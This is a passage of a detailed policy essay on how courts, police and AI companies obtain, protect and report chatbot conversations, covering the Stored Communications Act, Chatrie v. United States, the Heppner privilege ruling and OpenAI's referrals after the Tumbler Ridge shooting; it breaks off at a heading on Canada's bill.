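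In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, published by CNN in October, reported his objection. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

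Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to a September New York Times article, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Since September 2025, however, Anthropic's consumer policy has allowed it to train on the chats of users who do not opt out. The denial and the policy could both be true if the denial concerned the particular model or type of account that the Copenhagen team used.

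The similarity between the two findings is weak evidence of a leak, because scientists often make the same discovery independently, particularly when they search the same kind of data. The Copenhagen team can show when it described the work to Claude and what its account settings were. Other biologists can compare the two findings or try to repeat the search. If Anthropic published the instructions it gave the agents, biologists could also judge how much people had guided the agents.

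Anthropic may well be telling the truth about its internal restrictions, but its customers cannot check whether anyone at the company opened the transcripts, or what went into the model's training data. For that, the company would have to let an independent auditor examine its access logs and training records. An inspector general can do this kind of check at an American intelligence agency, at least in principle.

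### Technical limits on what a company can see

Some systems reduce the need to trust the company by keeping information from it. They differ in what they hide and from whom.

Processing on the user's own device hides the most. If a phone can summarise a message by itself, the prompt never reaches the company, and a court would have to look for it on the phone. But a phone can run only fairly small models. If an iPhone user chooses to pass a harder request to ChatGPT, Apple's protections no longer apply.

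For requests that need a server, a company can use confidential computing, which means processing data in a sealed part of a machine that even the machine's operator cannot inspect. Apple's version is called Private Cloud Compute. By Apple's account, it works as follows:

1. The phone checks that a server is running software that Apple has published for outside researchers to examine.
2. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it.
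3. The server works out the answer, sends it back and deletes the request.

This is meant to hide the content from Apple's staff and to leave nothing for a hacker or a court to find later. Users must still trust the hardware, which Apple designs, and hope researchers would notice a flaw in the software. The system also limits how much of a user's history Apple can keep for personalisation, which may explain why companies that sell chatbots that remember a user's past chats have been slower to adopt it.

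Under a zero-retention contract, the company's computers process the prompt as usual, but the company agrees not to store it afterwards. This protects the text from later readers, including the company's staff and the other side in a lawsuit, but not while the model is answering. The customer has little way to confirm that the company complies. OpenAI offers these terms to businesses that connect to its models directly, but not to people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts. If the customer keeps its own copies, a court can order the customer to hand them over.

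AI companies can study chats without their researchers reading individual conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Clio drops groups with too few users, so an analyst might learn that many people ask about visas without reading anyone's visa question. OpenAI used software to classify a million messages for a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, and none of the researchers could read the messages.

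These methods help protect chats from curious employees, but they depend on the model leaving out the right details. Anthropic has used Clio to find networks of accounts that break its rules, so the company can trace the analysis back to particular users when it wants to. The original conversations also stay in storage. When music publishers sued Anthropic over copyright, the company agreed to hand over a sample of five million prompts and answers, and Wang cited that case when she ordered OpenAI to produce its 20 million.

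## Police demands for chat records and Chatrie v. United States

Police usually want one person's records, whereas the newspapers suing OpenAI wanted millions of strangers' conversations. The main American rules for police access come from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which forbids communication and storage companies to disclose the contents of customers' messages, with listed exceptions. The Fourth Amendment may separately protect the same messages, to an extent that depends on a line of Supreme Court cases, most recently Chatrie v. United States in June 2026.

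### Subpoenas, orders, warrants and emergencies

Police can compel a company to hand over data in three ways, all set out in one section of the Act, 18 U.S.C. § 2703. In an emergency, they can also ask the company to help without a legal order.

| Method | What police need | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A grand jury, court or authorised agency issues it, without probable cause | Name, address, payment details and similar account data |
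| Court order | "Specific and articulable facts" that give a judge reasonable grounds to think the records matter to an investigation | Other records about the account, such as activity logs |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, which a judge must assess | Contents: prompts, replies and uploaded files |
| Emergency request | A danger of death or serious injury, which the company assesses | Whatever the company agrees to disclose |

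In a fraud case, a detective could use a subpoena to find out who pays for a ChatGPT account. To read what that person asked ChatGPT, the detective would have to persuade a judge that the chats probably contain evidence of the fraud. Meanwhile, the detective can make OpenAI preserve the chats for 90 days, and for another 90 on request, in case the suspect deletes them. Under its policy, OpenAI (2026) tells users about a government demand before complying, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances such as an emergency.

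The Act protects contents less firmly than the table suggests. An older text of the Act, published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lets officials obtain material from a storage or processing service with only a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer first. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in United States v. Warshak that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a provider. According to the legal publisher Best Lawyers, the court found the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it lets the government read such emails without a warrant. The ruling binds courts in only four states, but large technology companies adopted the warrant rule nationwide.

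OpenAI follows it too. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy that mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant". *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes that Congress require a warrant for all contents and let defendants exclude evidence that officials obtained in breach of the rule.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Act covers message services and public storage or processing services. Section 702 also uses these two categories, and most chatbot companies probably fit them. But Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision on whether a conversation between one person and a chatbot is a protected communication.

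The main doubt, as under Section 702, is that a prompt has no human recipient. Riana Pfefferkorn, a surveillance-law researcher at Stanford, answers that courts have treated website visits as electronic communications for more than 20 years, although those also involve only a person and a machine. Her *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) adds that courts have counted search queries as contents, which makes it hard to see why prompts would not count. Pell and Salgado reach the same conclusion from the Act's legislative history. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers at a 2026 privacy conference mostly agreed, but warned that the Act's outdated definitions could still lead a judge to decide otherwise.

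If chatbots fell outside the Act, users would lose its warrant rule and its ban on voluntary disclosure, so police could try to get conversations with a subpoena and a company could hand them over without being asked. But because Section 702 shares these categories, a ruling that protects Americans' chats from local police could also strengthen the government's case for demanding foreigners' chats.

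### How many requests the companies receive

Government requests to OpenAI for content have risen quickly. OpenAI reported eight in the first half of 2024, 13 in the second half, and 75 in the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic received two such requests in the second half of 2025.

The table omits the first half of 2025. "Answered" means that the company disclosed at least some data.

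| Company and period | Non-content requests | Answered | Content requests | Answered | Emergency requests | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Jan–June 2024 | 29 | 18 (62%) | 8 | 6 (75%) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–Dec 2024 | 57 | 43 (75%) | 13 | 10 (77%) | 1 | 1 (100%) |
| OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | 224 | 146 (65%) | 75 | 62 (83%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | 620 | Not published | 146 | Not published | 28 | Not published |
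| Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 | 20 | 7 (35%) | 2 | 2 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic (2026) had not listed a report for the first half of 2026 when it updated its transparency page on 23 July.

These numbers are tiny for services of this size. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, about one for every 9.5 million weekly users at the time. The New York Times and its fellow plaintiffs obtained 20 million conversations through a single lawsuit. The companies also turned down many requests. The reports do not give reasons, but in some cases a company may have had no matching data.

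The growth in requests is more worrying than their number. Content requests to OpenAI nearly doubled between the last two periods, while its weekly users grew by about a quarter, from 800 million to 1 billion. Requests to Google also grew quickly after police discovered that it could tell them whose phones had been near a crime. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. These figures exclude cases in which a company reports a user to the police on its own initiative.

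Companies can publish the number of national security demands they receive only as a range. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, technology companies pressed for permission to publish these numbers. The government argued that exact figures would help its targets work out which services it was watching, and in 2015 Congress allowed companies to publish ranges. A company can report a half-yearly total in bands of 250, or a yearly total in bands of 100 after a year's delay. OpenAI chose the first option and reported 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic chose the second and reported 0–99 demands targeting 0–99 accounts for the whole of 2024.

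Both ranges include zero, but even at the upper limit, the government's demands to OpenAI in the second half of 2025 affected 249 accounts. The government had about 350,000 targets under Section 702 that year. If American intelligence agencies were reading foreigners' chats on a large scale, they were not getting them through legal demands to OpenAI.

### The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

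In October 2025 a court in Maine unsealed a federal search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, the first known warrant of its kind according to *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025). Homeland Security Investigations, a federal police agency, had been trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites used to share images of child sexual abuse. While chatting with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and passed on some of his prompts and its replies.

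The agency showed a judge two distinctive prompts and the replies to them. The warrant required OpenAI to find the account and hand over its other conversations, the user's name and address, and any payment data. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and the government later arrested a suspect.

Police use most warrants to look for evidence against a suspect, but they used this one to find out who had written a piece of text. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, calls this a "reverse prompt warrant". She thought it was properly limited because only one account was likely to contain those exact prompts and replies. But a warrant for everyone who had searched Google for a certain street address might identify party guests, a taxi driver and a pizza courier as well as an arsonist.

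A request for every user who asked ChatGPT how to get an abortion in Texas would have the same fault and would probably reveal more about each person. It would also be a form of tasking, because the police would choose what OpenAI searches for. OpenAI's policy requires police to identify the account they want "unambiguously", which should rule out such requests if the company enforces it. But if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find a thousand the same way.

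In a later case, the FBI used a warrant to obtain the Grok prompts of a man it already suspected of stalking, according to course slides from Stanford University. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) reported that Diggs, a former US attorney in Texas, predicted "a lot more warrants" like the one in Maine.

### From dialled numbers to phone locations

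Police conduct a "search" under the Fourth Amendment when they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and they normally need a warrant to do so. In the 1970s the Supreme Court made a large exception, called the third-party doctrine, for information that people voluntarily give to someone else, such as a company. The Court applied it to bank records in United States v. Miller (1976) and to the telephone numbers a person dials in Smith v. Maryland (1979). The Court reasoned that anyone who reveals something to a bank or phone company takes the risk that the company will tell the government.

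This may have seemed tolerable when a phone company knew only whom someone had called, but by 2018 it knew roughly where most Americans were all day. In Carpenter v. United States, police investigating a series of robberies obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone-mast records from his mobile carriers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that they used a court order under the Stored Communications Act, so they did not have to show probable cause. The Supreme Court held that obtaining the records was a search, because location records revealed far more than dialled numbers and people did not really "share" them, since a phone produces them automatically. The Court limited its ruling to records covering seven days or more.

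Chatrie began with a robbery on 20 May 2019, when an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, but witnesses had seen the robber apparently talking on a phone, so the police obtained a geofence warrant, which makes a company identify the phones inside an area at a particular time. Google ran a service at the time called Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres.

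1. Google gave the police anonymous data on the 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. The police chose nine of them, and Google disclosed their movements over two hours, including outside the circle.
3. The police chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

Chatrie was charged with the robbery and asked the courts to exclude the location data. The trial judge found the warrant unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. An appeals panel then decided that there had been no search, and the full appeals court split seven to seven on that point when it reheard the case.

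On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conducted a search when they obtained Google Location History data. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion treats this data as a stronger case for protection than the phone location records in *Carpenter*. Location History was more precise and recorded a position about 720 times a day, against 101 for Carpenter's phone. People also used it as a private journal, to recall a restaurant or a holiday. Kagan compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

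The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that even one trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer, and that police who open a front door slightly are still searching the house. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch Location History on. But Google prompted people repeatedly, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not tell them how closely it would track them. Kagan wrote that almost everything on a phone requires a similar choice, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

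In the main dissent, Justice Samuel Alito thought Chatrie was in the same position as the bank customer in Miller, because Chatrie had given information to a business in exchange for a service and the business had used it for its own purposes, including advertising. The request covered two hours around a public place, and most Google users did without the service. Alito also objected that the ruling would change nothing for Chatrie, because the good-faith exception would almost certainly keep the evidence admissible. *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a criminal-law post by the UNC School of Government, agrees on that point.

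The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled its last two steps invalid because the police, not a judge, chose whose data to examine more closely. She noted that officers had at first asked for further data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. In this case, Google's lawyers protected bystanders better than the warrant did. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

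### Does the reasoning reach chats?

Kagan's comparison with emails and documents fits chatbot conversations well, though she did not discuss chatbots. People write their own prompts, return to old conversations and can delete them. Police can search a chat history years later, even if they did not suspect the writer at the time. The government had argued that a single stop at a doctor's office does not reveal the reason for the visit, but a chat often reveals that reason.

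Before the ruling, the lawyers on Perkins Coie's panel argued that conversations about health, beliefs and relationships are even more sensitive than location data. The EFF, which filed a brief supporting Chatrie, expects the ruling to have broad consequences for data from other apps. The law firm WilmerHale, whose brief supported neither party, is more cautious. Its paper *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts are more likely to protect material the more users treat it as their own and the more it reveals about their personal activities.

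Justice Neil Gorsuch would instead abandon both the privacy test and the third-party doctrine and ask whether the data was Chatrie's property. He thought it was, partly because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it and Google had promised to protect it. Much the same is true of a typical chat history.

Best Lawyers, however, warns that Chatrie is about location and does not by itself establish a right to privacy in a prompt. Alito wrote that search histories still fall within the third-party doctrine, and a search query is the closest older equivalent of a prompt. Google carries an email to someone else, but a chatbot user writes to the company's own system, which may use the conversation for training, memory or advertising. That makes OpenAI look more like the bank in Miller than a postal service. Many people also still manage without a chatbot, whereas 91% of Americans own a smartphone.

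These objections have some force, but the Court has already rejected arguments similar to most of them. Google used location data for its own business too, and Kagan refused to make constitutional rights depend on how many people use a feature. Warshak addresses the gap that Best Lawyers identifies, because it protects the contents of messages directly. So courts will probably require a warrant for ordinary chats. They may hesitate to do so when AI agents and plug-ins pass a user's data through several companies, which the Perkins Coie panel saw as a weak point.

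Such a ruling would change little about how police normally obtain OpenAI users' chats, since the company already demands a warrant. It would matter more at companies with looser policies. It would also give defendants a way to challenge evidence, because the Stored Communications Act does not let them exclude chats that police obtained by violating it. Neither the Act nor Chatrie settles how broad a reverse prompt warrant may be, and Chatrie did not address government purchases of data from brokers.

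### Whether a chat can be privileged

Legal privilege can keep police from reading a conversation even when they have a warrant. Confidential conversations with a lawyer are privileged if their purpose is legal advice. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit or trial, usually with their lawyers.

The case of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with securities fraud, tested both rules. After receiving a grand jury subpoena and hiring lawyers, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, and later gave them to his lawyers. The FBI found the reports when it searched his home. They were among 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Client's AI Chats Aren't Privileged. What's the Rule for Counsel?* (2026).

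In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in United States v. Heppner that prosecutors could use Heppner's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. He added that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' data and disclose it to the authorities.

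Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, accept the result but reject Rakoff's last reason, the privacy policy. They point out that lawyers store privileged files every day on cloud services with similar policies, such as Google Workspace. Under Rakoff's reasoning, a defendant who speaks little English could lose privilege by using an AI translator to write to a lawyer, though a human interpreter, at $50 to $150 an hour, would have preserved it. They are right that the rule would most hurt people who cannot afford an interpreter. Chatrie, decided four months later, also weakens Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy, at least by analogy. The Court found that Google's users could expect privacy in their location data even though Google had warned them that it might share the data with the police.

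Other rulings have been more favorable to users. In the same month as Heppner, a federal court in Michigan held in Warner v. Gilbarco that the work-product doctrine protected the ChatGPT exchanges of a woman representing herself. In a 2024 copyright case against OpenAI, a judge protected prompts written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, except those they had relied on in their complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* noted that Rakoff himself suggested Claude "might arguably" count as a lawyer's agent if a lawyer had directed its use. The decisions so far seem to depend more on who was using the software and why than on the software itself.

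Sam Altman wants lawmakers to go much further and create an "AI privilege". In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that people who talk to a therapist or lawyer have legal privilege, but that "we haven't figured that out yet" for ChatGPT (SOFX, *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Used in Lawsuits, OpenAI CEO Warns*, 2025). The idea is appealing because many people now ask a chatbot what they would once have asked a professional.

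But lawyers and therapists owe their clients duties in return, and can lose their licences for betraying them. Curl and Kshirsagar doubt that a person could have such a relationship with software. A privilege that only kept chats out of court would leave OpenAI free to use them for training or to choose advertisements, which a lawyer could not do with a client's secrets. Such a privilege could also help OpenAI resist demands like those of The New York Times. And a privilege covering every conversation would protect many chats unrelated to advice, possibly including those that investigators sought in the Maine case.

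A narrower version would be easier to defend. Congress or the courts could protect a chat when the same exchange with a human interpreter, accountant or other helper would have been privileged, whatever the company's terms of service. That would cover the defendant who used an AI translator, but probably not Heppner, because he was working without his lawyers' direction.

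## When a company reports its users: the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A warrant helps police only if they already suspect that a chat exists. In June 2025 OpenAI found a user whose conversations broke its rules. It banned the account but decided not to contact the police, who had not asked about the user. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

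### What OpenAI admits and what others allege

Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. Most of what is known about OpenAI's part comes from a letter that O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. She wrote that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's account and that human reviewers had considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required for a referral at the time.

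Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then told the police about it.

In April, Sam Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Altman did not concede that OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police or that a call would have prevented the attack, and the lawsuits depend on these two points.

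Other claims come from outside the company. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, wrote that OpenAI employees had argued over the flagged messages and that some had urged the company to alert the police. *Danger was flagged, but not reported*, a Future of Good op-ed, says that roughly a dozen employees were involved and that the messages described scenarios of gun violence. O'Leary's letter mentions no such argument and does not describe the messages.

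By September, OpenAI and Altman faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The victims and families allege that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the chats. Eby blamed OpenAI for the latest 30 lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

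The plaintiffs sued in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The company asked the federal court there to dismiss the cases, arguing that most of the witnesses and records are in British Columbia and that the cases raise questions about local policing, mental-health treatment and gun rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quoting the motions). This argument is reasonable for the shooting itself, but OpenAI presumably has the evidence about what its reviewers saw and why they decided against a referral.

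On 21 September the province filed its own suit in California. It alleges that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP, or Royal Canadian Mounted Police, is Canada's national police force.

That allegation will be hard to prove, because the police already knew a great deal. The law professor Robert Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that officers had answered several mental-health calls at Van Rootselaar's home and that she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, and their lawful owner, who was not the shooter, had petitioned for their return.

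Diab uses these facts to argue that OpenAI knew much less than the professionals did. But they also support referring the messages to the police, because messages about gun violence that might mean little to a reviewer in San Francisco could have meant much more to an officer who knew about the guns and the hospital stays. A referral eight months before the attack might have led the police to look at the household again, but no one can know whether it would have.

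### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how a conversation can reach the police.

1. Detection. Software looks for signs of danger in what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.
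2. Human review. Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on.
3. Ban. OpenAI closes the account, may close the user's other accounts, and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Investigation. In a small share of cases, staff assess the danger using structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
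5. Referral. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Monitoring and reporting users is the closest OpenAI comes to the work of an intelligence agency. OpenAI decides what to look for, its staff analyse what the software finds, and the company may report a named person to officials who can arrest them. The user has no say in any of these steps, though the purpose is much narrower than an intelligence agency's.

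OpenAI's threshold for referring users to police has changed since June 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI publicly described it as "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, and said it did not refer cases of self-harm. Many users were angry that it reported anyone. Futurism quoted a blogger who recalled Edward Snowden's disclosures about technology companies and the NSA, and thought it reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT was now passing interesting material to the government. Six months later, Canadian ministers criticised OpenAI for reporting too little.

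Under the newer criteria, a user does not have to mention a target, a weapon and a time before OpenAI can judge an attack imminent. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated systems should be.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months" before her letter, probably before the attack. If the new rule was already in force, OpenAI had apparently not applied it to people it had banned under the old one. Diab reports that in March Altman assured Solomon that the company would review past cases. Reviewing them makes sense after this failure, but it also lets OpenAI judge old conversations by a rule that did not exist when people wrote them.

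### How many users the companies report

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is about one for every five million weekly users. In the first half of 2026, governments asked OpenAI for the contents of users' accounts about 73 times a quarter. If these rates are typical, OpenAI now makes referrals nearly three times as often as governments ask it for content.

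OpenAI said its referrals were disrupting violent plots and linked to two news reports as evidence, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accuse the farmer of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

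His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that investigators received only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If this is true, the gap is serious, because the replies could show whether he was planning a crime, writing fiction or following the chatbot's suggestions. The case also shows that an American company's judgement about a chat can reach a foreign government, in this case Brazil's, through the FBI.

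OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received its referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of these figures.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy allows it to disclose users' data on a "good faith belief". The Stored Communications Act uses a similar test. It allows a company to voluntarily disclose a customer's messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

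Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives no number for referrals about violence, only for those concerning children. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house that passes them to the police. Of these, 12,614 were for material it found by hash matching. OpenAI also publishes reports on its child-safety referrals. American companies must by law report child sexual abuse material that they know about, and a hash match with a known image is fairly easy to verify, unlike a violent intention.

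Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in those six months. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one in nine of those appealed. The reversals show that reviews find many mistakes when users can appeal, but the bans covered every kind of violation, so this is not an error rate for threats of violence.

Neither company publishes how many conversations its software flags for possible violence, how many of those a person reads, or how many referrals turn out to be mistaken. Without these numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a company reports too many or too few people.

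### Why most alarms are false

Very few people who write about violence are planning any. Most are writing crime novels, playing games, studying history or venting about a boss. Because real plans are so rare, even an accurate test for them produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a company has a billion users, and over three months one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, is planning serious violence and shows some sign of it in a chat. The company's software flags 90% of these people and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then pass on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, and investigators pass on what remains at the same rates. All these rates are invented, and most are probably generous to the company.

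| After this stage | Dangerous users remaining | Other users remaining | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 900 | About 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Human review | 810 | About 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Investigation | 729 | About 100 | 88% |

If the company sent every flag straight to the police, the police would receive about 11,000 a day, and roughly one in 1,100 would be a real case. After one round of human review, there would still be 12 false alarms for every real case.

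The reassuring result in the last row depends on the investigators making different mistakes from the reviewers. Both groups mostly read the same text, so convincing fiction that fooled the reviewers may also fool the investigators. If the investigators caught only half of the remaining false alarms, the company would report about seven harmless people for each dangerous one.

The results also depend on how common dangerous users are. If there were ten times as many, 45% of the cases left after human review would be real. But nobody knows the true rate, and it may well be lower than one in a million.

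OpenAI's 200 or so referrals suggest a very strict filter. For half of them to be right, OpenAI could wrongly refer only about 100 people out of a billion. If 1,000 users were dangerous, it would also miss 900 of them. A company can lower its threshold to catch more dangerous users, but it will report more innocent people, and the police will have less time for each case.

### A duty to warn

American law already requires some professionals to break a confidence to prevent violence. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had the campus police detain Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

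In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person their patient seriously threatens. Depending on the case, they might warn the victim, call the police or do something else. California later enacted a narrower duty, which applies to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

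Supporters of a similar duty for AI companies can argue that OpenAI had a warning nobody else had, and that businesses should not be free to withhold such warnings. CIPPIC adds that there is no clear law on when companies must alert the authorities, so they decide for themselves and face few consequences if they are wrong. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) also says it is uncertain whether current law required OpenAI to report.

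The analogy with a therapist is imperfect. A therapist knows the patient, can ask more questions and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. An AI company has to screen a billion strangers to find the dangerous ones, and although it has an exact record of what they typed, it often knows nothing about their medical history or access to weapons. The Tarasoff case is also weak evidence that telling the police is enough, because they heard about Poddar before he killed Tarasoff.

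Diab worries that companies would protect themselves from liability by reporting anything ambiguous. Police would then have to sort through the reports, and people might stop using chatbots to think about painful feelings. The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) quotes Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary. She thinks Canada could pass a reporting law but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

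Civil-liberties critics also object that referrals amount to private policing. A judge decides whether to issue a warrant, and OpenAI usually tells the user about it, but the company's own employees decide whether to make a referral. In describing its process, OpenAI promises users an appeal against a ban but doesn't mention telling them about a referral or letting them contest it. Telling a dangerous person immediately would often be reckless, but that doesn't justify never telling someone the police have cleared.

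One compromise would be to put an independent body of threat-assessment specialists between the companies and the police. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to a central agency, which decides what to pass on. Diab doubts that such a body would solve the problem, because it would still depend on companies scanning private conversations and see only fragments. He prefers voluntary agreements for police and mental-health experts to help design the companies' rules.

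He is right about the fragments, but OpenAI scans conversations whether or not such a body exists. A specialist body could compare reports from several companies, record how many were mistaken and learn from them. Voluntary agreements would leave these records with the companies, which have published very little. The best case is for a narrow legal duty that would apply only after a trained person had read the conversation and judged the danger serious, and that would not make companies look for more such conversations.

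### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment restricts the American government, not private companies. OpenAI needs no warrant to search its users' chats for its own reasons, and it can show the police what it finds if an exception in the Stored Communications Act applies. Even if courts extend Chatrie v. United States to chatbot conversations, that would not stop a company from reporting users on its own initiative.

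The rule changes when a company acts as an instrument of the government. Courts usually ask whether officials knew about and encouraged the search, and whether the company meant to help them or had its own purposes. The government does not always have to order the search. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches even where federal rules merely permitted them. The government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that it wanted them done and wanted to share the results.

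For this reason, American law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find but does not require them to search for it. Courts have generally treated the searches as private because companies have business reasons for keeping such material off their services. If a law made OpenAI scan every chat for threats, a court would be much more likely to decide that OpenAI was searching on the government's behalf. A defendant could then ask the court to exclude the chats, so a law intended to stop violence could make it harder to convict someone.

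US law also limits what police can do with a referral. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder. The Supreme Court let federal agents look again without a warrant because the employees had already exposed the contents. But a private search does not entitle agents to look further. So if an OpenAI reviewer reads 20 messages and sends them to the police, the police can read those 20 without a warrant, but they would normally need one for the rest of the account.

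The law is less clear when only software has read the messages. In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's software matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, and a police officer opened them although no Google employee had. A federal appeals court in California ruled that the officer needed a warrant. Another appeals court had ruled the opposite way a year earlier because it considered the matching technology reliable enough. A classifier's prediction of someone's intentions is far less reliable than an image match, so human review protects a prosecution as well as the user.

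A triage body might face the same limit in the United States. In 2016 another appeals court treated NCMEC as part of the government, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice. Under that reasoning, specialists at an official agency could not freely read more of a person's chats than the company's staff had read.

### Canada's bill

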